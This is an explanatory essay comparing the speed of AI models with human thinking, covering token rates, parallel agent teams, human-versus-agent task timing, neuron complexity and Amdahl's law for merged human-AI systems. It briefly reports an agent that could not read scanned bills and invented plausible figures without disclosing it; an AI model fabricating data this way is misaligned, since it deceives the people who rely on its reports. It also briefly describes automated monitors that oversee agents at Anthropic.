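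HC1 can run only one model, which was already a year and a half old when the chip came out. Changing the model requires manufacturing a new chip, which takes about two months according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), a Russian report on the chip maker AMD's purchase of Taalas for up to $2.9 billion. AMD completed the purchase in November 2026 and plans to use the technology alongside its GPUs, but it hasn't announced when products will appear.

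Slower services make up most of the market. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026) lists speeds that the testing company Artificial Analysis had measured by June. The fastest model listed, Mercury 2 from the company Inception, is a diffusion model. It drafts many tokens together, rather than one at a time, and then improves the whole draft over several passes.

| Model | Tokens per second | Milliseconds per token | Source |
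|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 68 | 14.7 | Edwards |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | about 170 | 5.9 | Edwards |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 222 | 4.5 | MEO Advisors |
| gpt-oss-120b | 358 | 2.8 | MEO Advisors |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on Cerebras | over 1,000 | under 1 | OpenAI |
| Mercury 2 | 1,075 | 0.93 | MEO Advisors |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Cerebras | about 2,000 | 0.5 | kaitchup |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas HC1 | about 17,000 | 0.06 | Taalas |

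Claude Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's most capable public model in February 2026. The larger and better models released since then don't seem dramatically faster. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote about 78 tokens a second in August. In the late-2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most capable, while the fastest were Celeris-1 and K2 Horizon, a model with 23 billion active parameters. None of the four fastest models was among the four most capable settings. A speed of 17,000 tokens a second is therefore a poor measure of AI in general, because it comes from a model that people wouldn't choose for a hard problem.

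### Why reasoning models take minutes

A model that writes 68 tokens a second produces about 50 words a second. People who ask the best models hard questions wait much longer for an answer than that speed implies, because most of the tokens aren't part of the answer. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, the leading companies have trained their models to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. Users see this reasoning only in summary or not at all.

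The extra text gives the model more serial steps. The small Llama 3.1 has 32 layers and the 70-billion-parameter version has 80, so each can do only a limited number of operations in sequence per token, however many the chip does in parallel. This limit resembles Feldman and Ballard's hundred-step limit on quick recognition in the brain. If a problem needs more steps than one token allows, the model can write down an intermediate result and use it as input for the next token.

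Suppose a question needs 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a 300-token answer. At 68 tokens a second, the whole response takes about two and a half minutes, so the answer averages only two tokens a second over that time. The response takes 10 seconds at 1,000 tokens a second and 0.6 seconds at 17,000. These times assume that the faster model needs no more reasoning and gets the answer right, which is doubtful if it is also much smaller.

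Published speeds don't include this wait. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* defines output speed as the tokens received per second after the first piece of the response arrives. This measure leaves out any earlier delay and doesn't depend on how many tokens the model uses to solve the problem.

For an agent, a model that works through a task by running programs and reading the results, generating output takes only part of the total time. OpenAI estimates how long Codex-Spark needs for a programming task by adding the time it takes to generate output, read input and run tools to the network delay. Reading input, called prefill, is fast because the model can process many input tokens in one pass.

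A task that generates 20,000 output tokens and spends 140 seconds on everything else would take about 440 seconds at 67 tokens a second and 160 seconds at 1,000. Generation is 15 times faster, but the whole task is only 2.7 times faster. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a job that isn't sped up limits the speed-up of the whole. OpenAI had to work on the other delays as well, and cut the overhead of each exchange between the user's computer and OpenAI's servers by 80 percent. Codex-Spark also saves time by making small edits and running tests only when the user asks for them.

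### Many copies from one reading of the weights

The chip spends nearly all its time reading weights, so operators can use its idle arithmetic units to process other texts. In this technique, called batching, the chip reads a group of weights once and can then use it for the next token in each of 100 conversations. Each conversation counts here as a separate copy of the model because it follows its own line of thought, though all the copies on a chip share one set of weights.

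Each copy also has its own cache of intermediate results from the text so far, which the chip has to read for every token. If the weights take up M bytes and each of n caches takes up C, the time per token is at least (M + nC) / W. The table uses 49 gigabytes for the weights, one gigabyte for each cache and the same 8 terabytes a second.

| Copies on the chip | Milliseconds per token | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, all copies |
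|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 160 | 160 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 136 | 1,360 |
| 50 | 12.4 | 81 | 4,040 |
| 100 | 18.6 | 54 | 5,370 |

Running ten copies together barely slows each one. A hundred copies together write 34 times as much as one, but each runs only a third as fast. The calculation is more complicated for mixture-of-experts models, because different copies need different groups of weights, so the chip has to read more weights as the batch of copies grows. That gives operators a reason to spread such a model over many chips and run very large batches.

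An operator can use the same hardware to run a few fast copies or many slow ones, and the slow ones cost far less per token. Anthropic charges a premium for the mode that runs Claude Opus 4.6 at two and a half times its usual speed, which is consistent with each fast copy taking up capacity that several slow ones could have used. As in the van example, batching raises both throughput and latency. A person waiting for one answer would want a fast copy, while a company with 10,000 documents to check would want many slow ones.

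### What do more copies add?

Bostrom's list of the advantages of digital minds, which AI Impacts reprints, includes several that depend on copying. Software can be copied until it fills the available hardware, whereas a human child starts out knowing nothing of what its parents learned. He also imagined a billion copies of a program that periodically synchronise their databases, so that each knows what all the others learned in the previous hour.

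Every copy of today's models starts with everything the model learned in training, but copies only partly share what they learn afterwards. What a copy finds out during a task usually exists only in its own text and cache, and the weights stay the same. If one agent discovers that a certain test always fails on Windows, the others can use this only if it writes the finding down and they read it. Copies read quickly, so they can share notes much faster than people can, but somebody still has to decide what is worth writing down and who needs it.

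The simplest way to use copies is to give them all the same problem. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues tested repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. Their model fixed 15.9 percent of the bugs with a single attempt at each. When it made 250 attempts at each, at least one attempt succeeded for 56 percent of the bugs.

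That is an impressive gain for a model that hadn't learned anything new, but it is much smaller than the formula predicts. If the attempts had been independent and the chance of success had been the same on every problem, ten attempts would have been enough to reach 82 percent. The copies had the same weights and tended to fail on the same problems, so many of the later attempts added nothing. Someone also has to identify the attempt that worked, though tests can do this automatically for software. Brown and colleagues found that, without such a check, voting among the answers or having another model choose stopped improving results after at most a few hundred attempts.

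Copies can also divide a problem among themselves. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one such team at Anthropic, in which a lead agent splits a question into parts and sends other agents to research each one. On the company's internal test, the team did 90 percent better than a single agent, though it used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Questions of this kind suit a team well because the agents can work independently. For example, one agent can look up the directors of one company without knowing what another agent has found about the next.

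On other tasks, a single agent does better than a team. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team across 180 combinations of model, team and task. They gave teams and single agents the same computing budget, so a team could not win simply by using more computation. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did about 81 percent better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each action changes what is possible next, every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70 percent. The teams used much of their budget on messages between agents, which left less for planning.

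Teams also tended to help little or do harm once a single agent could solve about 45 percent of the tasks. Newer models may coordinate better than the ones in this study, which could move that threshold, but better coordination would not remove the serial steps.

### Porting Bun in eleven days

In May 2026 a large team of AI agents took on a job that was unusually easy to divide among them. Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript, was written in the language Zig. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using Claude agents to translate its 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had troubled Bun. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he is not a neutral source, but the code and its history are public.

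Sumner set up about 50 workflows, repeated cycles of work that many agents carry out together. For each piece of code, one agent wrote the translation and at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw only the changes and were told to assume the code was wrong, because Sumner thinks an agent, like a human programmer, is biased in favour of its own work. At the peak, 64 agents were active and together wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

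Sumner spent three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and they put the results in a guide for all the agents. A second file listed how long each piece of data should stay in memory. With these two files, an agent could translate its part without checking the others' work. Sumner tried the method on three files before using it on all 1,448.

The agents began interfering with each other's work within about two minutes. They shared one copy of the code, and some ran commands that set aside or erased changes the others had not yet saved. None of them knew what the rest were doing at that moment. They had this problem despite having the same weights and the same goal, contrary to Bostrom's suggestion that a "copy clan" of near-identical programs with a common goal would avoid the coordination problems of human groups. Sumner banned the commands and divided the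 agents among four separate copies of the code, because the disk didn't have room for 64.

The translation itself took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but none of the code worked yet. Parts of it depended on each other in circles, and the agents had to untangle these before the compiler could list the roughly 16,000 errors. The agents divided up the errors and fixed them in roughly half a day. The program then had to start before anyone could test it. The first full round of tests failed in 972 files. That number fell to 23 two days later, and everything passed on all six platforms after several more days.

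The agents recorded 695 sets of changes in the public log in their busiest hour, on 6 May. On 13 May, the day before the work ended, they recorded no more than 14 in any hour. By then there were few faults left to share out, and for each one the agents had to run the tests, find the cause, make a change and run the tests again, so another 60 agents would have helped little.

The token count shows roughly how much speed the project gained by running copies in parallel. The team produced 690 million output tokens in eleven days, or about 730 a second, which is about 11 a second for each of 64 agents. A single copy writing without a break at Claude Opus 4.6's speed of 68 tokens a second would have needed 117 days, so by this measure the 64 agents together were only about 11 times as fast as one copy. The comparison is loose because Sumner used a newer model, not all 64 agents were running the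 whole time, and a single copy would also have had to wait for the tests.

One stream at 1,000 tokens a second could have written the same amount of text in eight days. Codex-Spark could not have done the job, since it is a smaller model and can process less text at once. But a frontier model at that speed might have replaced the whole team, which would have removed the risk of team members overwriting each other's work. It would also have finished the last week of tests and repairs faster, at least when the tests were quick.

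The translation introduced 19 known faults that the tests missed, which is few for a million new lines, and the developers have since fixed them all. Bun had an unusual advantage in its test suite, which makes more than a million separate checks and doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in. The old program also defined almost everything the new one should do. A team designing a program from scratch would have had neither the tests nor an existing program to follow.

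### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026 to show outsiders how much AI is helping to build its successors. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. That is nearly 500 times as many as Sumner had at his peak.

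Anthropic also analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents that month. The decisions may not have come from exactly these 30,000 agents, but if they did, each agent made one about every 80 seconds on average. That is slow for software, which suggests that the agents spend most of their time reasoning at length or waiting for programs to run.

Anthropic's estimated acceleration is smaller than the number of agents might suggest. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and published its findings in November. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought much of the increase came from AI itself and confidently ruled out growth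 in training compute as the explanation.

Doubling the pace of a large research company is a big effect, but it is tiny next to the number of agents. The two can't be compared directly, because Anthropic was already using agents a year earlier and many of those running now do routine work. METR warned that it might have overstated the acceleration, because the gain may not extend to messy tasks that are hard to grade. Anthropic also removed details from the report, which makes the report difficult for others to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions, including that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

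Some limits on the agents are outside the software. An experiment that trains a model for a week still takes a week even if a thousand agents are waiting for the result, and each experiment needs chips that could otherwise run agents. Anthropic has made the broader point that no amount of intelligence could show within days what a drug does over decades of use, as summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

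People are another limit. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, so more agents would mainly lengthen the queue of code awaiting review. The company has automated most of its supervision of the agents' behaviour. One monitor checks every action before it happens, usually within seconds. Another flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of them reach a person, as Raj notes in *AI is now building AI*.

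## How large is the gap when like is compared with like?

A machine's speed advantage over a brain depends on what we count. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom compares processor cycles with neural spikes and gets a ratio of ten million to one. If we count words instead, the ratio can be as low as thirty to one, and people finish some everyday computer tasks faster than machines do.

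| Unit | Machine | Brain or person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component rate | 2,000,000,000 cycles a second | 200 spikes a second | 10,000,000 to 1 |
| Signal speed | 300,000,000 metres a second | 120 metres a second | 2,500,000 to 1 |
| Serial steps | 100 layers × 100 tokens = 10,000 a second | about 100 a second | 100 to 1 |
| Words, at 1,000 tokens a second | 1,000 × 0.75 × 60 = 45,000 a minute | 150 a minute, spoken | 300 to 1 |
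| Words, at 100 tokens a second | 100 × 0.75 × 60 = 4,500 a minute | 150 a minute, spoken | 30 to 1 |

The component ratio uses the neuron's peak firing rate. If it instead used the average rate of a cortical neuron that fires two spikes a second, the ratio would be a billion to one, although that neuron might pass on a sudden signal just as quickly as one that fires more often.

The ratio of signal speeds in the table compares light in empty space with the fastest axons, the best case on each side. Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024) write in *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* that computers process information up to eight orders of magnitude, or a hundred million times, faster than the brain. But they give the speed of light as 3 × 10¹⁰ metres a second, which is its value in centimetres, and this slip probably explains why their ratio is higher than the table's. They also point out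 that electrical signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light. Using that speed would halve the ratio in the table.

The row for serial steps is only an illustration. It treats each layer of a model as one step and assumes that each neural step takes 10 milliseconds. If the brain performs only 30 steps a second, in line with Bostrom's lower estimate, the ratio rises to about 330 to one. Faster hardware can raise it much further. The small Llama model on Taalas's chip has 32 layers and generates 17,000 tokens a second, or 544,000 steps a second. With 10-millisecond neural steps, the ratio is then more than 5,000 to one.

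The rows for words count every token, including reasoning that the user never reads. If we count only the answer, a model that spends two and a half minutes on a 225-word reply produces 90 words a minute. People talk faster than that, though someone facing a hard question would also need time to think before speaking.

### How long whole tasks take

A fairer test is to give people and AI agents the same job and time them. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, did this with 16 tasks, such as checking attendance records, modelling stock prices and designing a logo. They hired three qualified freelancers for each task and ran four agent set-ups on every task. On tasks that both the people and the agents completed successfully, the agents took 88.3 percent less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast.

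Part of the reason is probably that the agents wrote programs for nearly everything. An agent would write a short script to clean up a spreadsheet, for example, while a person might do it by hand in Excel.

The agents' success rates were also 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower than people's. One agent couldn't read the scanned bills it needed, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Work like that is quick to produce, but someone has to check it, and the 8.5 figure leaves out that time. Workers who handed a whole task to AI took 17.7 percent longer than those who used none, partly because they had to check and fix the result. The 17.7 percent figure is weak evidence because it rests on about three people. Only about a quarter of the 48 workers used AI, and most of those used it for single steps.

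Companies that already use agents report similar or larger gains. People interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) said that an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times faster than giving the task to someone on the team. This ratio compares waiting times, though, and a colleague may take hours mainly because they are busy with something else. Developers of voice systems, by contrast, said latency was their biggest problem, because callers expect replies at the pace of conversation.

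Agents are slower than people when a job consists of small actions on a screen. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,910 short tasks, such as filtering a table or moving a slider. A person took 4.8 seconds on average, and the fastest combination of model and interface took 3.7 times as long. The comparison slightly favours the person, who did each task twice and had only the faster attempt counted, but that is unlikely to explain a factor of 3.7.

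The person needed 2.7 steps per task on average, and each step took less than two seconds. An agent typically captures the screen at every step, sends the image to the model, waits for a response and then clicks. At 100 tokens a second, which is thirty times faster than people speak, a model that writes 200 tokens before each click spends two seconds on writing alone. Reading the image and sending data over the network add more time, so the model can be slower than a person using a mouse.

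On longer tasks the agents can fall much further behind. *OSExpert* (2026) reports that agents took about 5 to 50 times as long as human experts on complex computer tasks. One OpenAI model spent four to six minutes on an average task and succeeded at almost none. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) found in *OSWorld-Human* that most of the delay came from calls to the model for planning, reflecting and judging results. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones, and the best agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary.

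Newer models may do better, and some of this delay comes from the design of the agents. Most agents in the *OSExpert* tests replanned after every change on the screen. *OSExpert* narrowed the gap substantially with an agent that explores a program beforehand and learns reusable skills.

At the other extreme, Sumner's AI agents translated Bun about 33 times faster in elapsed time than human engineers would have, if we accept his estimate for the engineers. But that compares 64 agents with three people.

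All these ratios apply only when both sides can do the task. Bostrom distinguishes a speed superintelligence, which does what people do but faster, from a quality superintelligence, which does things people can't do in practice (summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide). There is no meaningful speed ratio for a problem that a person could never solve, or for a slider that an agent never manages to set correctly.

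### METR's time horizon measures difficulty

METR's time horizon measures how hard a task an AI system can do, not how long the system works. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The 50 percent time horizon is the human completion time at which the predicted chance of success is 50 percent. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If faster chips let GPT-5 do the same work in half the time, its horizon would stay the same.

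METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Agents write code faster, and they also take fewer actions, because they can often write a program in one go and need to look up less. METR doesn't publish exact times, which vary greatly with the agent's set-up and the company that runs the model. The contractors lack the background knowledge that an employee would have, so METR's human times are probably too long for ordinary work, and an agent's lead over someone who knows the project would be smaller.

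METR (2026) reports that the horizon is also 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks, partly because the models perceive poorly. So agents are less capable as well as slower at the kind of work Guan and colleagues tested.

### Is a neuron comparable to a processor cycle?

The ten-million figure may also be a comparison of unlike things, because a neuron does far more between spikes than an arithmetic unit does in a cycle. If a neuron does as much work as a small computer program, we learn little about how fast either system thinks by dividing cycles per second by spikes per second.

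Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to find out how complicated a neuron is by training artificial networks to imitate one. They simulated a large cell from a rat's cortex in detail, sent random patterns of signals to its synapses, and recorded when it fired. A network given the same signals was trained to predict, for each millisecond, whether the cell would fire. A single artificial unit was enough to imitate a simple textbook neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The realistic cell required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each.

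The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, published by ELSC, the brain research centre where the three scientists work, puts the network's size at 600 to 900 artificial neurons. Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, channels that respond to local voltage as well as to the transmitter, so neighbouring synapses affect one another. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer could imitate it.

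Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, calculates that the seven-layer network needs about 20 billion operations, half of them multiplications and half additions, for each second of the neuron's activity. A processor that did one multiplication and one addition per cycle, at two billion cycles a second, would need five seconds to imitate one second of the neuron, so by this measure it is five times slower despite its ten-million-to-one lead.

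That doesn't mean a neuron can do whatever such a network can. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's other work. The network also imitated a simulated cell, and a smaller network might have done so equally well. According to ELSC, how much of this capacity the brain uses is a question for future research. Still, the result makes it hard to defend equating one spike with one cycle.

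### How much the brain computes

Carlsmith mainly wanted to estimate how much computation would be enough to match the whole brain. He wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. One of his methods starts from the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, the brain handles 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ of these events a second. He allows 1 to 100 operations for each event, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

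Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, given the right software, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. If every neuron needed its own seven-layer network, the total would be about 2 × 10²¹, twice that upper figure. He doesn't rely heavily on this number, partly because it comes from a single study that hadn't yet appeared in a journal when he wrote.

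He also discusses an argument by Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now head of Anthropic, that less computation is needed. In Carlsmith's example, a neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one threshold takes about 1,010 operations. Giving it ten branches, each with its own threshold, raises the total only to 1,120. But this assumes the simulation updates every input at every moment. If it computes at a synapse only when a spike arrives, as in Carlsmith's main estimate, computing the branches every millisecond could multiply the total by 100 or more.

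An AI chip that does five quadrillion (5 × 10¹⁵) operations a second has five times the capacity of a brain if the brain does 10¹⁵. If the brain does 2 × 10²¹, matching it would take 400,000 such chips. We therefore can't tell from raw capacity which is ahead, and Carlsmith warns that a real machine would also need enough memory and fast enough access to it.

A model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro does about 98 billion operations per token. With 100 layers, that is roughly a billion operations per step. Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the brain takes 100 steps in that second, it does ten trillion operations per step, or 10,000 times as many as the model. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ puts the ratio anywhere from 100 to a million. Some of the brain's work goes into seeing, breathing and balance, so not all of it contributes to the problem at hand.

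The category-error objection is therefore right about the work in each step, but a neuron still takes roughly 5 to 30 milliseconds to pass on a signal, however much it computes in that time. Counting each neuron as seven layers deep would give the brain 700 steps a second and cut the serial ratio from 100 to one to about 14 to one, but the person would not answer any sooner. Someone who needs ten seconds to weigh a choice needs ten seconds whether her brain does a quadrillion or a hundred quadrillion operations a second. In that time, a model that writes 100 tokens a second produces 750 words, which would take her five minutes to say aloud.

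## How much does a slow part hold back the whole?

How fast a person and software work together depends on whether the person is thirty or a thousand times slower, how much of the work the person does, and whether the software has to wait for that work.

### A 100-hour job

Suppose a job would take a person 100 hours, and in a merged system the brain still does 5 of those hours of work. The digital part does the other 95 hours of work 50 times faster, in 1.9 hours. If each part waits for the other, the job takes 6.9 hours, which is about 14.5 times as fast. The brain's 5 hours were 5 percent of the original time and are now 72 percent of the total.

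If the digital part is 1,000 times faster, it needs less than six minutes. The job then takes 5.1 hours, a speed-up of 19.6, and the person accounts for 98 percent of the time. Making the software another twenty times faster shortens the job by only about a quarter. No software can bring the job below five hours, so the speed-up can never exceed 20.

Amdahl's law generalizes this. If the brain still does the work that took a fraction f of the original time, and the rest runs k times faster, the new time is the original multiplied by f + (1 − f)/k. The speed-up is therefore 1 / (f + (1 − f)/k). As k grows, (1 − f)/k shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/f.

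The argument goes back to Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM who doubted that joining many processors together would make computers much faster. He observed that about 40 percent of the instructions computers ordinarily ran were housekeeping, such as managing data, and seemed to have to run in sequence. He thought designers might halve that share but were very unlikely to cut it to a third, which left a limit of five to seven times the sequential speed. He concluded that work on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing improved almost as much. In the 100-hour job, for example, with software 50 times faster than the person, halving the person's time would save 2.5 hours, while making the software another twenty times faster would save only 1.8.

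In a merged system, k would combine the gains from faster hardware and parallel copies, but a thousand copies would rarely make k equal to 1,000. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that the speedup from using teams of AI agents stayed well below Amdahl's limit, even on tasks that divide easily. On highly serial tasks, adding agents gave almost no speedup.

The brain may not be the only slow part. Suppose the software spends 10 of its 95 hours waiting for a laboratory test that nobody can speed up. With k at 1,000, the job takes 15.1 hours, and giving the person's share to the software would only cut that to 10.1.

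### How often can the system consult the brain?

A merged system can be very fast only if it leaves very little of the work to the brain. For a 100-hour job, the table shows the most hours of work the brain could do at each speed-up, and how many ten-second choices would fit into that time.

| Speed-up of the whole job | Largest share left with the brain | Time in a 100-hour job | Ten-second choices |
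|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10 hours | 3,600 |
| 20 | 5% | 5 hours | 1,800 |
| 100 | 1% | 1 hour | 360 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 6 minutes | 36 |

These limits assume that the software takes no time. An overall speed-up of 1,000 leaves the brain about 5.4 minutes if the software is 10,000 times faster than the person, and no time if it is 1,000 times faster.

People set f by choosing what to delegate. The 36 choices they keep could include what the goal is, how much to spend and when to stop, and a few of these might matter a great deal, however little time they take. But a person also has to know what they are choosing between. At 250 words a minute, they could spend the whole six minutes reading 1,500 words about a job that would have taken two and a half working weeks, with no time left to think. The software would have to select what goes into those 1,500 words, because the person wouldn't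 have time to do it.

### When the two capacities add up

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, starts from a model in which an augmented person's capacity is Φ + ΔΦ′, where Φ is the brain's processing capacity and ΔΦ′ is the machine's contribution. Because engineers can keep enlarging the machine, the total has no effective upper limit, and a slow brain only adds a little less to it.

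A slow part doesn't hold back a fast one when the two work independently. Suppose a person can assess 20 insurance claims an hour and the software 2,000. If they divide a pile of 10,000 claims between them, they get through 2,020 an hour and finish in just under five hours. But if the person has to approve each claim after the software has assessed it, they finish only 20 an hour, and the pile takes 500 hours. Software ten times faster would raise the first rate to 20,020 an hour and leave the second at 20.

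The capacities of the two parts add when they work side by side, but the slower part sets the pace when everything has to pass through both. In the first case the person has only a small role, since the software would still process 99 percent as many claims without them. Someone who merges with AI to have a say in what it does wants their judgement to affect the software's share of the work too, and that makes the software's steps depend on theirs.

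Kitamura finds the same limit on the capacity for consent, assuming that the brain itself must do any processing that determines whether a person has validly consented. Machines can help, but the brain still has to handle the information it exchanges with them, and it can't handle more than its capacity Φ. The capacity for consent therefore has a ceiling that depends only on the brain, however large ΔΦ′ becomes. Kitamura concludes that interfaces alone will eventually fail to keep up with AI.

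The proposed remedy is to add brain organoids, pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, and count them as part of the brain. In theory this raises the ceiling without limit, though Kitamura expects a larger organoid to pose a greater risk to the person's sense of identity. I doubt the ceiling would rise so easily, because people already have spare neurons and still can't make two decisions at once. More tissue might not allow more decisions per second, and the paper includes no measurements that would settle this.

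### Letting the software carry on

The software can keep working while the person thinks. If all its work in the 100-hour job could overlap with the person's, the job would take 5 hours instead of 6.9 at k = 50. The speedup would then reach the cap of 20 but couldn't exceed it, because the person's five hours remain. At k = 1,000, the overlap saves less than six minutes. In general, working at the same time instead of taking turns can at most halve the total time, and does so only if both parties' work takes equally long.

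Overlap is more useful when the software has other jobs to do. The software can work on a second project while the person considers the first, which raises throughput but doesn't finish the first project any sooner.

A program often reaches a branch, where the next instruction depends on a result that the processor doesn't have yet. In *Limits of Control Flow on Parallelism*, Lam and Wilson (1992) separated the instructions that depend on the branch from those that will run either way and so can go ahead. Similarly, while someone planning a wedding decides whether to hold it indoors, software can collect the guests' addresses, but it can't sensibly hire a marquee. Lam and Wilson found that programs with complicated branching had only modest parallelism unless the processor also guessed which way the branches would go.

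Working ahead requires finding out which steps are independent, and work has to be redone when somebody gets this wrong. The person also has to remember where each of several half-finished projects stood when returning to it.

A system could avoid waiting for the person by making a provisional choice that they can overrule later, but this would weaken their control over the decision. At 100 tokens a second, one copy of a model writes 60,000 tokens while someone thinks for ten minutes. If all of that work builds on the provisional choice, overruling it means throwing the work away, which gives the person a reason to accept a choice they wouldn't have made.

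### Preparing for several answers

The software could instead prepare for every answer the person might give and keep only the work that fits the actual answer. One yes-or-no question requires two versions of the work. If each question affects what follows, ten unanswered questions require 1,024 versions, and twenty require more than a million. Lam and Wilson dismissed covering all paths in a processor for this reason. A 1972 study had found that executing both sides of a branch could give an impressive speed-up, but the design was too expensive to build. Smotherman, in *Eager Execution / Dual Path / Multiple Path*, a history last updated in 2010, knew of no commercial processor that had ever executed both sides.

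Commercial processors guess the likelier path instead. Lam and Wilson cite methods that were right more than 85 percent of the time, but the choices of a person or an AI agent are harder to predict. In *Speculative Actions*, Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) tried guessing ahead in chess games between two copies of GPT-5. While one player thought about its move, a faster setting of the same model guessed three possible moves, and the opponent began preparing a reply to each. The three guesses included the actual move 54.7 percent of the time, which saved 19.5 percent of the playing time.

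The saving was smaller than the success rate because the method looks just one move ahead. Under their formula, if one of the guesses is right with probability p, the method saves at most p / (1 + p) of the time in a long game. That limit is about 35 percent at a success rate of 54.7 percent, and only half even with perfect guesses. The actual saving was lower still because guessing takes time and some positions need little thought. Making three different guesses per move at this success rate would use more than two and a half times as many tokens as ordinary play, according to their formula for token use.

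Guessing several moves ahead can exceed the limit of one half, but only if the slow party can also work on several moves at once. Two AI players can do that by running more copies. A person can't think about tomorrow's question on five different assumptions while still deciding today's. So in a merged system, preparation can hide the software's working time but not the brain's. In the 100-hour job, the hidden time is again at most 1.9 hours when k is 50 and less than six minutes when k is 1,000.

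*Speculate with Memory* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents could use idle time, including time spent waiting for a user. An agent can guess the user's reply and start its next step early. A correct guess saves the time that step takes or the waiting time left after guessing, whichever is shorter. Suppose a person takes 30 seconds to reply, the agent's next step takes 5, and guessing takes 2. A correct guess then saves 5 seconds out of 35. If one guess in five is right, the average saving is one second, or about 3 percent.

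Guessing right one time in five is realistic. On simulated customer-service tasks, Li and colleagues' guesser was right 12.7 percent of the time, or 19.9 percent once it could draw on records of earlier tasks. On simulated household chores, which are very repetitive, the records raised its success rate from 16.3 to 40 percent. Li and colleagues let the software act on a guess only when the action changed nothing, such as looking something up. It could fetch a customer's order before the customer finished typing, but it couldn't cancel the order on a guess.

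### Doing a bigger job

Gustafson (1988) gave a different reply in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*. At Sandia National Laboratories, he and his colleagues ran three physics simulations on a computer with 1,024 processors. The serial part was 0.4 to 0.8 percent, so Amdahl's formula would have limited the speed-up to about 110 to 200, but they reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021.

They got these results by enlarging the problem. Gustafson pointed out that people with a more powerful computer usually run a more detailed simulation in the same time, rather than the same simulation in less time. The extra detail adds parallel work, while serial tasks such as loading the program take about as long as before. If s′ is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine and N is the number of processors, the scaled speed-up is N + (1 − N)s′.

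By this reasoning, the slow brain seems to barely limit a merged system. If the person works for 5 hours and the software works for 95 hours at 1,000 times human speed, together they do in 100 hours what would take the person alone 95,005 hours. That is about 950 times faster, only 5 percent below the speed of the software working the whole time.

Amdahl's law still holds for the larger job. The person's 5 hours are about 0.005 percent of the 95,005 hours, and putting that fraction into Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 950. The system is fast because the brain does a far smaller share of the work. The person has about a fifth of a second for each hour of work that the software replaces. Enlarging the job also doesn't produce the original answer any sooner.

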